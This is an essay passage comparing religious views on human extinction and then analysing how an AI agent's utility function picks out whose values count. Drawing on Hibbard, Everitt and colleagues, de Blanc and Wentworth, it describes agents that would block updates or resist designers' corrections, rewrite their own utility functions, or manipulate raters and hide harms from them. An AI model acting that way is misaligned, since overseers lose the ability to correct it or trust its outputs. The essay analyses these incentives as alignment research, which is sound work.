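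An early Buddhist discourse also makes a prediction about humanity's future. According to the introduction to *The Wheel-turning Emperor (Excerpt)*, a partial translation, people once lived for 80,000 years. As their conduct worsened, the lifespan fell to the present 100 years, and it will fall to ten. During the "sword-interval" that follows, people will hunt one another like game. According to Access to Insight, an online library of Buddhist texts, a few people will hide in the wilderness until the slaughter is over and resolve to live virtuously. Lifespans will climb back to 80,000 years, and another Buddha will appear, called Metteyya in Pali and Maitreya in Sanskrit. In *Maitreya and the Wheel-turning King*, Anālayo (2014) translates a Chinese version that also contains the prediction.

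A Buddhist who takes the story as prophecy has reason to think that humanity will survive until Maitreya comes. The introduction presents it as an illustration of the power of skilful action, and read that way, it doesn't guarantee survival. On either reading, the recovery starts with a few people who behave better, which would be little comfort to someone concerned with how many people died.

Modern Buddhists often use more familiar terms. *The Moral Imperative of Climate Change* (2025) quotes a warning that "future human generations will inherit a vastly degraded planet", but also notes that Buddhist religious texts do not discuss moral action on the environment. Concern for "future human generations" refers to whoever comes later and does not depend on rebirth. A Buddhist can hold this concern as part of compassion for all sentient beings, as long as she does not care more about human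 suffering merely because it is human.

### Daoist delight in change

Daoists have a different reason not to cling to a person's present form. *Transience, Responsible Transformation, and Deep Time in Daoist Thought* (Miller, 2024) begins with the Dao, or "path", which in the *Daodejing* gives birth to all things and keeps them changing. Miller thinks Daoists tend to celebrate this change because it makes life possible. Species could not evolve, for instance, if no animal ever died. One passage of the *Daodejing* describes living plants as soft and tender and dead ones as withered, and associates the strong and stiff with death.

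The *Zhuangzi*, another early Daoist classic, has a more comical example. Master Yu, bent double by illness, imagines that his left arm may turn into a rooster, in which case he would keep watch at night, or that his buttocks may become cartwheels, in which case he would never need a carriage again. Another character wonders whether the Creator will make a dying friend into a rat's liver or a bug's arm. Miller stresses that these men are delighted rather than merely resigned.

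Miller does not discuss human extinction, so we have to infer what it would mean for someone who valued transformation for its own sake. Such a person would not object if *Homo sapiens* gradually became another species. If humans vanished and left a living planet behind, she might grieve for them without thinking that what ultimately matters was gone. She would object to a war that sterilised the Earth, because it would end the process of transformation itself. Her value refers generally to the flourishing of things through change, not to particular people or the human lineage.

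She would not necessarily welcome Future 4. Miller complains that plastic and the data "cloud" seem soft and fleeting but persist for ages, and add nothing to the vitality of the cosmos because they "refuse to die". The same complaint would apply to artificial minds that copied themselves unchanged forever, however happy they were, but it might not apply to minds that grew, changed and gave way to others.

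Accepting your own death, though, is very different from accepting everyone's. Master Yu jokes about his own arm, and the rejection of destructive military power is one of the most consistent themes in the *Daodejing*. Daoists also admire longevity. In another story from the *Zhuangzi*, a gnarled tree survives because carpenters have no use for it. Miller reconciles longevity with the acceptance of death by treating a long life as "extended transience", a long time spent changing rather than permanence in one form. A Daoist could hope for humanity to last as the tree did, by not overreaching, and so prefer Future 2 or 3 to Future 1 without wanting people to stay as they are.

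Daoist ideas also change where we draw the boundary between ourselves and later people. Daoist art depicts the body as a landscape of mountains, clouds and stars, and Miller describes bodies as porous, since we live by taking in the world and releasing it. Abe and colleagues say that the barriers between present and future people dissolve in such bodies. But the water in our blood will pass through beetles and rivers as well as grandchildren, so this connection gives future humans no special place.

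Miller admits that Daoists have not been deeply concerned with imagining their children's futures. One reason may be that the traditional calendar repeats every sixty years, so that 2023 and 2083 have the same name, and nothing in it suggests that later times should be better. This view gives less support to Parfit's hope for achievements greater than any so far. Some Daoists did think about what descendants receive. In the *Taiping jing*, an early religious scripture, the wrongs of earlier generations accumulate as an inherited burden, and later generations suffer for them.

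### Souls, Adam and the end of history in Christian thought

The eternal life Christians hope for would extend a person's future without limit, but it would not make her the same person as anyone who lives later. A value about the ten people therefore covers what happens to them even after the world ends, but still excludes D and E. If each soul lasts for ever, the 60 units that each of the ten gives up in Future 2 matter little compared with what follows death. The members of D matter enormously to a Christian who cares about all souls, because they too may gain or lose eternal happiness.

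Augustine argued in *On Christian Doctrine* that we should enjoy only God for his own sake, and that we should love even our neighbours for the sake of God. In *On the Good of Marriage* he imagined someone asking how the human race would survive if everyone abstained from sex. He answered that he wished everyone would, for the right motives, since the City of God would then fill more quickly and the world would end sooner. On this view, extinction through universal holiness would be no loss. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, notes that Paul also seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, regarded reproduction as evil.

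Riedener himself works from Thomas Aquinas and reaches the opposite conclusion about human-caused extinction. Aquinas thought that God's plan shows in the inclinations he gave us, including the inclination to have and raise children. An individual may remain celibate, because the duty to procreate falls on humanity as a whole. If we caused our own extinction, we would collectively and irreversibly fail in every part of our purpose, since nobody can flourish in any way without being alive.

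Riedener adds that such an extinction would involve pride, which Aquinas considered the gravest sin. We would probably have died from technologies that we wrongly thought we could control, and we would have made a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Both arguments concern what we would have done, not the loss of future happiness, so neither applies to extinction by an unforeseeable asteroid. Many Christians reject Aquinas's views on contraception or suicide, but Riedener thinks they can still accept both arguments in a milder form.

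His other argument draws on Aquinas's view that humans are God's image because we alone among bodily creatures can know God. Riedener sets aside cases in which another intelligence replaces us, but if artificial minds could know God, his argument would seem to give them the same dignity.

Descent from Adam defines the human family more narrowly. According to Paul, all die in Adam and all will be made alive in Christ. In *Why God Became Man*, Anselm argued that God could not have made a new man, unrelated to Adam, to atone for human sin, because such a man would not belong to the race that owed the debt. This is close to the lineage swap. A second humanity that arose separately might have reason, language and knowledge of God, but it would not be the family Anselm described. Christians who accept evolution and read Adam as a symbol can understand the family as everyone who shares the human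 condition, and they may be more willing to include newcomers.

Others give creation a larger place. In Genesis, God calls the world good before any human exists, tells people to fill the Earth and subdue it, and puts Adam in a garden to till and keep it. Christians who emphasise the keeping see humans as stewards of something that belongs to God. On this view, humans fail if they ruin creation, even if they all survive. Human extinction would leave creation without its keeper but would not necessarily destroy it.

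Most Christians also expect Christ to return, raise the dead and judge them. They disagree about what happens to the Earth. In the second letter of Peter, the elements melt in fire, whereas Paul wrote to the Romans that creation itself would be set free from decay. Someone who expects the Earth to be renewed can more easily see her work for the future as a contribution to something that will last. *A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk*, an article for a Catholic publication, has the similar theme of cooperating with God in humanity's future.

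People can trust God to guide history and still need to act to protect it. *Christians and effective altruism* observes that shaping the future yourself seems much less important if you believe in providence, though a recent Christian book recommends nearly the same efforts as secular authors do. Riedener rejects the objection that God would not let us die out. After the flood, God promises Noah never to destroy the Earth by flood again, but does not promise to stop human beings from destroying themselves.

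### Stewards and souls in Islam

The Qur'an contains a version of a replacement test. God tells the angels that he will place a *khalifa* on Earth. They ask why he would put a creature there that would cause corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. If praise were all that mattered, angels would do as well as people. God replies only that he knows what they do not.

*Khalifa* can mean a successor or a deputy. The early commentator al-Tabari recorded several interpretations, including that humans succeeded earlier inhabitants of the Earth, that human generations succeed one another, and that Adam and those who obey God judge on his behalf. Many modern Muslims understand the word to mean steward and derive from it a duty to care for the Earth. Ibn Taymiyya, a fourteenth-century theologian, objected to calling anyone God's deputy, since a deputy stands in for someone absent and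 God is never absent. These readings have different implications for humanity's future, because a succession of generations has to continue for humans to fill the role, while a single generation could be God's deputy and then end.

In another verse, God says that he created humans and jinn (beings made from fire) only to worship him. For Muslims who take this as the final purpose of human life, their deepest value refers to God, or to the worship of God. Each soul also has its own destiny. No one bears another's burden, and on the Last Day God will judge everyone who has ever lived. Muslims believe that people share dignity through their common descent from Adam but, unlike many Christians, do not believe that they inherit his guilt.

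One passage about those descendants has a consequence much like that of rebirth. God draws Adam's offspring from the loins of his children and asks, "Am I not your Lord?", and they testify that he is. Many Muslims take this literally, as an event before birth at which every future human was present. If those souls still exist, a value about existing souls already covers the people of the year 3000, although none of them has lived before. Al-Zamakhshari, a twelfth-century commentator, read the scene as a figure of speech, and on his reading it doesn't imply that future people's souls already exist. Even the literal reading would not show that extinction leaves some souls waiting forever, because God may have called only those he knew would be born.

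The Qur'an does not promise that humanity will last on Earth. In it, God warns people that he could remove them and bring a new creation in their place. According to a saying of the Prophet Muhammad in *Sahih Muslim*, the end will come only when nobody on Earth calls on God any longer. Worship of God, which matters most, would then disappear from Earth before humanity did, and the dead would still rise to be judged. Someone who holds this view would consider a soul's separation from God a greater loss than the end of humanity.

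Expecting the world to end does not entitle people to bring the end about or neglect the world in the meantime. The Qur'an compares killing one innocent person to killing all humanity. According to a saying attributed to the Prophet, a man holding a palm shoot when the Last Hour arrives should plant it if he can. Nobody will eat its dates, so he cannot be planting it for later generations.

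## Writing the value into an agent's utility function

An artificial agent that chooses by calculation cannot compare two futures until its utility function has a rule that picks out whose welfare or values count. The rule has to work on whatever description of the world the agent has. A person can leave such terms undefined, as a Muslim can live by the word *khalifa* without deciding whether it means a successor or a deputy.

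### How Hibbard's agent finds the people it serves

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, works out such a rule in unusual detail. His agent has no direct access to the world. It has only a history h = (a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ), in which each a is an action it took and each o is the observation that followed. From its history up to time m, written hₘ, it learns a model of its environment:

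λ(hₘ) = the program q with the highest value of P(hₘ | q) × prior(q)

Here P(hₘ | q) is the probability that q would have produced those observations in response to those actions, and prior(q) is how plausible q was beforehand.

The agent then scores the state of the world according to its model, not its observations. In one of Hibbard's examples, the utility function is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. An agent that scored its observations could score highly by pointing its camera at a film of a healthy man. Scoring the modeled state removes this incentive, because an agent that stops watching the real Smith gets worse at predicting how he is and so at helping him. The value is about Smith's health, just as the mother's value is about her son and not her belief about him.

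Hibbard writes such a function with two arguments:

u(hₘ, h) = proc(λ(hₘ))(h)

The first argument, hₘ, determines the model. The procedure proc searches that model for whatever the value refers to, such as John Smith, and returns a utility function. That function scores h, a possible longer history that begins with hₘ. If h leaves the state of the world uncertain, the agent averages over the possible states, weighting each by its probability.

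Hibbard gives the agent a reference set, R, so that it serves many people's values. (He calls the set D, but we already use D for the descendants in Future 2.) The designers compile R as an explicit list of humans alive at time m. The agent's model contains a simulation of each of them, and the agent asks each simulated person to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. Simulated parents answer for young children. If the agent simply averaged these ratings, it might raise its score by changing the people who give them. Hibbard's example is an AI that performs brain surgery on a man so that he will be pleased whatever it does.

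He therefore adds a third argument, which fixes when the agent reads people's values:

u(hₘ, hₓ, h′) = (1/n) × Σ f(r(d, hₓ, h′)), over every d in R

In this formula, h′ is the future the agent is scoring, n is the number of people in R, and r(d, hₓ, h′) is the rating that person d, as she is at the end of history hₓ, would give that future. The function f rises more and more slowly, so raising a low rating counts for more than raising a high one by the same amount. Hibbard first sets hₓ equal to hₘ. The people of time m then rate every future by the values they had at that time, so the agent gains nothing by performing surgery on them later. Similarly, someone offered heroin can judge an addict's life by what she cares about now rather than what she would crave as an addict.

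Hibbard fixes the date of the values and, separately, keeps R, the list of people, as it was at time m. Otherwise the agent would have a reason to create new humans whose values are easier to satisfy.

### Three ways to choose the set

The four futures show why the choice of R matters. To keep the sums simple, we leave out f, add up welfare instead of averaging ratings, and suppose at first that people care only about their own welfare.

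If R is a fixed list of the ten existing people, the agent chooses Future 1, and humanity ends with the ten. A fixed list does not always lead to this result, because Hibbard's agent asks people for their values, and they may care about the human line or all later welfare. The agent gives the future whatever weight the people on the list give it, and people born later have no say.

Now suppose that the agent determines R from the future it is scoring, so that everyone who lives in that future counts. Consider a variant of Future 2 in which 100 people who are easy to satisfy replace D. Both groups would have the same homes, food and illnesses, but the replacements would rate these conditions at 90, while the members of D would rate them at 50.

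| Future | Fixed set, total | Set read off the future, total | Set read off the future, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 400 | 5,400 | 49.1 |
| 2, with people who are easy to satisfy | 400 | 9,400 | 85.5 |
| 3 | 400 | 6,400 | 58.2 |
| 4 | 400 | 12,400 | 59.0 |

Replacing D raises the total by 4,000 and the average by 36, although nothing has improved except the ratings. Whether this is a mistake depends on what welfare is. Someone who thinks welfare is contentment may welcome the replacements, much as Shiller recommends artificial minds without unfulfillable desires. Someone who thinks it also includes health or knowledge will object that the agent has produced people who score well on its measure. Any error in how the function measures welfare gives the agent a reason to create people for whom the error is large.

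A fixed list also becomes outdated. Hibbard thinks it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to serve our old values after we had changed, and asks whether we would want today's world "run according to human prejudices of past centuries". He concludes that the agent must periodically learn a new model and reread people's values, and suggests a way to revise R. If the agent reread the values without revising the list, everyone on it would eventually be dead.

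Hibbard gives members who have died by the time of hₓ a score of zero instead of removing them from the average. Suppose nine people rate a future at 0.8 and one rates it at 0.2, for an average of 0.74. If the dead were removed, the agent could raise the average to 0.8 by killing the person who gave the low rating. Because the dead score zero, killing her lowers the average to 0.72.

The third way to choose the set is to update it each generation. Suppose the ten have had 100 descendants, and the next update will add these descendants to R. After that update, the agent will carry out one of two plans.

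| Plan | The ten | The 100 descendants | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 90 each | 10 each | 900 | 1,900 |
| Share | 40 each | 50 each | 400 | 5,400 |

If the update goes ahead, the agent will choose Share. That outcome is worth 400 under its current function, and it could get 900 by blocking the update and choosing Keep. It therefore has a reason to block the update, even if the ten would lose up to 500 units as a result. If the descendants did not yet exist, the agent would have a stronger reason to prevent their births, since Future 1 scores 1,000. Hibbard describes this kind of problem as an inconsistency between an agent's utility function and its definition, because the agent's program contains a step that its utility function gives it a reason to remove.

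The designers might instead write the whole schedule into the function from the start, so that the people alive in each period score that period. The agent would then have no later change to resist. But the set of people whose scores count would again depend on the future, and the function would reward the agent for creating people who are easy to satisfy.

### Hibbard's way between the two problems

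Hibbard tries to avoid both problems with what he calls a self-modeling agent. It looks back over its past actions and works out how people, as they were just before each action, would score what followed, rather than calculating forward with today's utility function. It then learns from this record to predict the value of its next action. Because the people and their values change throughout the record, the agent learns to serve whoever is there at the time, and no scheduled update contradicts what it has learned.

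That alone would bring back the incentive to change people, so Hibbard adds a filter. Let B be the score that people as they were before an action give to the events that followed, and let A be the score that people at some later time give to the same events. If A − B is positive, the action seems to have made people easier to please. Hibbard offers three versions of the test, and a designer must choose one. In the first, the action fails if A − B is positive at any later time. In the second, it fails if the average of A − B over later times is positive. In the third, it fails if the sum of A − B is positive when later times get more weight. An action that fails counts as worth nothing.

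The surgery example fails the filter, as it should. If the ten rate events at 40 before the operation and at 90 after it, the difference is 50. Creating the easily satisfied people also fails if the later group of raters includes them, because the average rating rises from 40 to 85.5. But having the ordinary descendants of Future 2 fails too, because the average rises from 40 to 49.1. When people rate only their own welfare, the filter penalises them for having children who are better off than they are.

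Education causes a similar problem. Hibbard expects an advanced AI system that serves human values to educate people better, which will change what they value. If a music course lets people enjoy concerts that used to bore them, they will rate the same concerts more highly and the course will fail the test, whereas a course that left them harder to please would pass. Comparing ratings before and after an action cannot distinguish manipulation from learning to appreciate something, because the difference lies in how the change came about.

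Hibbard has no proof that an agent of this kind will keep to its designers' intention as it develops, and he recommends estimating the probability of failure and reducing it. He also warns that a proposal as complex as his probably contains errors.

### Letting members decide who joins

Hibbard suggests that a consensus of those already in R should judge who is human when the list is updated. This would let in beings that people create by new means and whose values deserve to be represented. The designers would not have to decide in advance whether an uploaded mind is human.

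The suggestion doesn't define consensus. If it means unanimity, any one of the ten can keep everyone else out. If it means a majority, the result can depend on the order in which candidates apply. Suppose five of the ten would admit the 200 artificial minds of Future 4, and the 100 human descendants are also waiting to join. If the minds apply first, they stay out, because five votes out of ten are not a majority. If the descendants join first and 70 of them favour the minds, the minds get in with 75 votes out of 110. If six of the original ten had favoured the minds, the minds could have joined at once. They would then have held 200 of the 210 votes and decided whether the human descendants could join.

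Members also have a selfish reason to refuse to admit others. Each of the ten has a tenth of the total weight, which falls to 1/110 once the descendants join. If the ten care only about themselves, they will admit nobody, and the agent will behave as it did with a fixed list. Voters have sometimes extended the vote despite this incentive, but the people they excluded had to wait. Swiss men voted in 1959 to keep women out of national elections and did not reverse the decision until 1971.

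An agent that scores futures by average ratings would have a stake in these votes, because it would gain whenever members admitted contented newcomers and turned away discontented ones. A procedure that is fair when people use it among themselves may not stay fair when a very capable agent can influence the voters.

### Which agents resist a change to their values

Whether an agent acts on its reason to block an update depends on how it evaluates the future. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of agent that can change their own utility functions.

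A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment, so it does best by giving itself a function that assigns the highest possible utility to everything. In one example, a chess-playing program finds a bug that lets it submit such a function through the window meant for chess moves. Its score is then perfect whatever happens on the board, so it has no reason to keep playing chess.

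An ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now, even if that function changes. It is therefore indifferent between modifying itself and staying the same, so it may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it correctly predicts that a new function would lead it to act differently. The chess program would predict that it would stop trying to win if it changed its function, so it would leave the function alone.

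The choice between Keep and Share separates the three.

| Agent | Value of blocking the update | Value of allowing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 900 | 5,400 | Welcomes the update |
| Ignorant | 900 | 900 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 900 | 400 | Resists the update |

The hedonistic agent welcomes the update, but this does not make it safer, because it would welcome an empty function even more. The ignorant agent is harmless here only because it is mistaken about itself.

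Hibbard proved that an ideal agent with unlimited computing power will keep its policy, and therefore its utility function, as long as it changes them only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later proved a stronger result about realistic agents. Even if such an agent breaks ties at random, every change it makes to itself will leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. This is reassuring if the original function is right, but if it is wrong, they expect the agent to resist its designers' corrections. If the function is supposed to improve as the agent learns about human values, they expect the agent to modify itself so that it stops learning.

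The proofs cover only changes that an agent makes to itself and whose effects it understands. It is natural to infer that a realistic agent would also resist outside changes, since it would lose just as much, measured by its present utility function, whoever made the change.

### When the agent's picture of the world changes

A collective value avoids the conflict over updates. If the utility function adds up the welfare of every member of the human lineage, it scores Keep at 1,900 and Share at 5,400 from the start, and nobody has to revise it when children are born. An impersonal value that adds up everyone's welfare needs no revision either. But the agent must be able to find the lineage, or welfare, in its learned model. Hibbard notes that a description in a utility function may match nothing in the model, or several things.

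The match can also fail later, when the agent replaces its model with a better one. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology is the set of states or things in a model of the world. In his example, an agent must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms of the kind the function refers to, in which case the agent can no longer tell which states are good.

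De Blanc's solution is to translate from the new model back to the old one. Let U be the utility function on the states of the old model, O₀, and let φ map each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the states of O₀. The agent scores a new state s by the expected value of U under φ(s).

To choose φ, de Blanc looks for the translation that makes the two models agree best. If you translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back, you should get nearly the same answer as if you had stayed in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and the models should also agree about what the agent will observe. De Blanc measures the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another, and has a program search for translations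 that make the total divergence small.

He tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and aims to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the program matches each end to the same end of the old corridor, the second place to the old second and the fourth to the old third. The middle place corresponds to the old second or third, each with a probability of about one half. The right-hand end still scores 1 and everything else scores 0, as one would hope.

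The result is less tidy for other goals. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth of the five places a score of 1 and the middle one a score of about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether these scores are right.

"Humanity" is more like the third place than the end of the corridor. Suppose an agent's old model sorts beings into humans and machines, and its utility function adds up the welfare of humans. Its new model has neither category, only individuals who resemble one another in various ways. In a version of Future 4, the 200 minds are uploaded human minds. If φ counts an upload as human with probability p, this future scores 400 + 12,000p. Future 3 scores 6,400, so the agent chooses the uploads over Future 3 if p is above one half.

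On de Blanc's method, p depends on what the old model was good at predicting. It would be high if the model mostly predicted what humans would say and remember, because uploads would fit the old category well, and low if the model mostly predicted how humans eat, age and have children. Whether humanity continues in the uploads would then depend on what was useful for prediction, and the ten might have wanted to decide that question on quite different grounds.

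Collective values have a further difficulty, because De Blanc requires φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels on their states. A second humanity that arose separately could have the same structure as ours. For the value to keep referring to our lineage, the agent's model would have to record how each population is connected to the agent or its builders. An impersonal value doesn't need this record, since it treats the two populations alike, but the agent still has to identify welfare in a model that may describe only particles or patterns of computation.

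De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for other researchers. It applies only to a certain class of simple models, requires the agent's sensors and means of acting to stay the same, and needs too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

### What human values point to

Even if the agent's model never changed, it would differ from ours. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth argues that human values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things we infer rather than observe. We see patterns of light, but we care about trees, cars and other people's happiness. We also care about how these things really are, even when we can never find out. For example, we can care whether a stranger we will never meet is happy.

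Some of the things we value may not exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI system that used her model of the world would make bad predictions wherever that model was wrong, but a system that used its own better model might find nothing in it for "ghosts" to refer to. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model. Wentworth thinks at least some of these variables correspond to real things. Trees, for instance, form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree tells you about others.

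The example of the uploads raises the same problem. The ten people value "humanity", and in their picture of the world every human has always had human parents, a human body and human memories. The AI system's model may represent these as three separate variables, and the ten have never had to decide which one they meant. Some of them may also believe that every human being has a soul, and that the soul matters most. If the system's model has no variable for souls, the system can't look up whether the uploads have them.

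Showing people pictures of possible futures and asking which they prefer is also not enough. Wentworth imagines that some of the futures contain a genocide in an obscure country. People rank a future low when they notice mass graves in a news report, but they miss most of the killing. The system may then learn to keep genocides out of the news.

One reader of the essay replied that people often discover that something they valued isn't part of the real world, and that they have ways of adjusting that they would endorse on reflection. The reader argued that an AI system should learn those ways and apply them to new cases, instead of researchers looking for a general method of matching one model to another and imposing it from outside. This seems right about uploads, because it is partly up to the people who value humanity to decide which of its features matter. But it makes the system's task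 harder, because the system would have to learn both what people value and how they would revise those values in situations that nobody has yet faced.

### Learning the object from choices and feedback

A system that learns values from behaviour may be unable to tell what kind of thing a person values. Many different values fit the same behaviour, which *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) calls the underdetermination problem. Someone who prefers Future 3 to Future 2, and Future 2 to Future 1, may want as much welfare as possible, or may want the human line to continue and do well. Her choices among these three futures don't reveal how she would rank Future 4. Wentworth adds that our behaviour reveals nothing about how much we value people our choices cannot affect.

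Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse a version of the problem in which people give feedback on what an AI system does. They suppose that a person judges a course of events by its features:

G = Σ (strength of each feature × how much she likes that feature)

In practice, an evaluator responds to the features she believes are present. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the system had known what they believed, it could have attributed their approval to grasping rather than hovering. Similarly, someone might praise a video of a thriving city because she mistook its artificial inhabitants for her descendants.

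Even a perfect account of her beliefs may leave her values ambiguous. Suppose the relevant features of a future are the total welfare of later beings and the welfare of human descendants. In Future 1 both are zero, in Future 2 both are 5,000 and in Future 3 both are 6,000. Her feedback on these futures would be the same whether she valued only total welfare or only descendants' welfare. Her feedback on Future 4, where total welfare is 12,000 and descendants' welfare is zero, would distinguish the two. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the cases a person judges, as she believes them to be, cover every combination of features that can occur. The swaps that replace one element of a future at a time serve the same purpose.

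Designers don't have a list of the features in people's heads, so Lang and Forré suggest using the features inside a large trained model instead. The method can work if a weighted sum of the model's features can reproduce each human feature in a way that fits people's beliefs. This may not be possible for some concepts. If someone counts a successor as human only when it is both descended from us and raised among us, no weighted sum of those two features will work, because it would have to be zero for either one alone and positive for both together. The method would then need a model that already had a feature for the combination. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré call it preliminary.

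### How far this applies to language models

These results concern agents with explicit utility functions, and much of the writing behind them was not about the AI systems of its time. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, for example, discusses a hypothetical future design whose utility function scores states of affairs, and sets aside the reinforcement learners that existed then, which only maximised expected reward. Large language models learn by predicting text and then from further training, and they do not contain a list like R that a programmer could read or edit.

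Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the older theory doesn't fit language models at all. Living things have their own goals because they must constantly maintain themselves to survive, and natural selection has equipped them to do so. Language models produce text for others and take their goals from users' prompts. They also absorb human values from their training text, so nobody has to write those values down. Heylighen adds that no physical computer could evaluate a realistic utility function, because the function would involve too many interacting variables.

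Hibbard agrees that nobody can compute his equations exactly and proposes to approximate them. An approximation may be enough to create the incentives discussed above. A chess program can't calculate the exact value of most positions, but it still defends its king. An agent can also have a reason to block an update without an evolved drive to survive. The agent choosing between Keep and Share tries to prevent the update because it would make its present goal harder to achieve, and that goal could have come from a user.

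Heylighen's point about prompts is stronger when a conversation is short. If a system's goal lasts only until the user's question is answered, the system has little reason to care what its successor will value next year. It has more reason to care if it keeps the same goal over long periods, understands that retraining would change that goal, and can influence the retraining. Experiments on a particular language model are needed to determine how far it meets these conditions, because the theorems about ideal agents cannot show this.

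Language models raise the question of the reference set even if they don't raise the question of resistance. A model trained on text absorbs the values of the people who wrote it, many of whom are dead, and further training adds the judgments of living people who give feedback. Future people are represented only by what these writers and raters want for them. As with Hibbard's fixed list, the people who count are those the designers could consult when the system learned its values. Retraining on newer text brings in later people, but the developers decide when to retrain and whose text to include.

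## Letting people's own values settle the reference

Developers who don't trust themselves to choose what a value should refer to could have an AI system work out what people would choose after careful thought. The system would then serve the living, the human lineage or welfare in general, depending on the result. The developers would still have to decide whom to consult and how to combine the answers.

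### How coherent extrapolated volition works

The best-known proposal of this kind begins with a man called Fred. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. In fact it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he said but has not helped him. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and what he would choose if he knew better his volition. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work it out from a model of her mind. Yudkowsky's system would do this for humanity as a whole:

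1. It models people's minds in as much detail as the prediction needs.
2. It works out what they would want if they knew more and could think faster.
3. It allows for the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, the murder is not part of his volition.
4. It predicts how people would change one another's minds if they "had grown up farther together".
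5. It looks for coherence, meaning wishes that many people would share and few would strongly oppose.
6. It acts on the coherent wishes and leaves other matters open.

Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, not just on how many people share them. A weak and confused preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the system to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, particularly when people's present selves would find the reasons hard to understand.

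Two days after writing this, he decided that he had confused two purposes. Rules that force compromise might suit a pleasant world, but they could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace. That design only had to find out what humanity would want to run next, which might be a constitution, a different procedure or no AI system at all. If people's wishes did not cohere, the system should shut down safely rather than force an answer.

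To apply this to the four futures, suppose the ten people still disagree after extrapolation. Some care only about the ten, some about the welfare of everyone in the human lineage, and some about the welfare of all beings.

| Whose welfare counts | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Future 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | 1,000 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| The human lineage | 1,000 | 5,400 | 6,400 | 400 |
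| Everyone | 1,000 | 5,400 | 6,400 | 12,400 |

Nobody prefers Future 2 to Future 3, so the system can rule out Future 2. Each of the other futures is somebody's favourite, but other people oppose it. The advice to leave options open favours Future 3, so it isn't neutral. In Future 3, 100 descendants could still decide to build artificial minds, whereas Future 1 leaves nobody to reconsider and Future 4 leaves no further humans. People who care only about the ten would reasonably object that keeping options open leaves the ten with 600 fewer units.

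### Why only the living are consulted

Yudkowsky consults "those billions now in existence". He writes that he also values the trillions or more who may live later, but he thinks any good future has to grow from the values of people alive now, and that some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs. If those people want to give chimpanzees a say, they can add them in the next round.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky, defends extrapolating everyone alive over several alternatives. It argues that if we ought to consult animals, extrapolated humans will realise this and include them, but a programmer who included them from the start might make a permanent mistake. Extrapolated animals might also want terrible things. There is a political reason too, since living people, unlike the dead, can support an AI project or fight over it, and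 "everyone alive" is a simple boundary on which they might agree.

The first and third reasons apply to future people too. The living can decide to give future people's wishes weight if they deserve it, and future people can't protest in the meantime. But Arbital also explains why the system should consult young children and isolated tribes, who have no power over AI projects either. One reason is that they will be present in the future that the system shapes. The members of D will also be present in that future if the ten choose Future 2. The best reason for treating D differently is that nobody can list the future people before making the choice that determines who they are. This is a practical obstacle to consulting them, and it doesn't make their welfare less important.

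A commenter on the page doubts that the boundary is as natural as it looks. Someone with many children might want to give weight to future generations, an old-fashioned person might include every human who has ever lived, and a rich person might weight people by their present influence. The commenter adds that equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of researchers, investors and regulators, and so seem a poor way to keep them from fighting over the system.

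Another worry is that most people might be selfish at heart, and would on reflection allow the torture of artificial minds as long as they themselves had rights. Arbital's tentative remedy is a check by the project's contributors. The system extrapolates everyone, then extrapolates the contributors separately and lets them accept or reject the result. If they reject it, the system repeats the process without the parts of people's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare. If they reject the second result too, the system shuts down.

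The remedy depends on whom "everyone else" includes. Suppose that four of the ten care about all ten but nobody who comes later. They seem to pass, because they are generous to everyone alive. But if "everyone else" includes descendants, they fail, and the second round excludes the only supporters of Future 1. The designers would have to decide whether future people count before they could use the procedure to ask anyone about it.

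### Consulting every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the volitions of all sentient beings, present and future, including animals and any digital minds that can feel. He imagines a system that extrapolated only the volitions of men, or only those of the head of the company that built it. Everyone else would matter only as far as those people, on reflection, cared about them. Perhaps they would care a great deal, but hardly anyone would accept the risk. Moret thinks animals face a similar but larger risk under Yudkowsky's proposal, because factory farming shows how little weight humans give to animal suffering when doing so is inconvenient.

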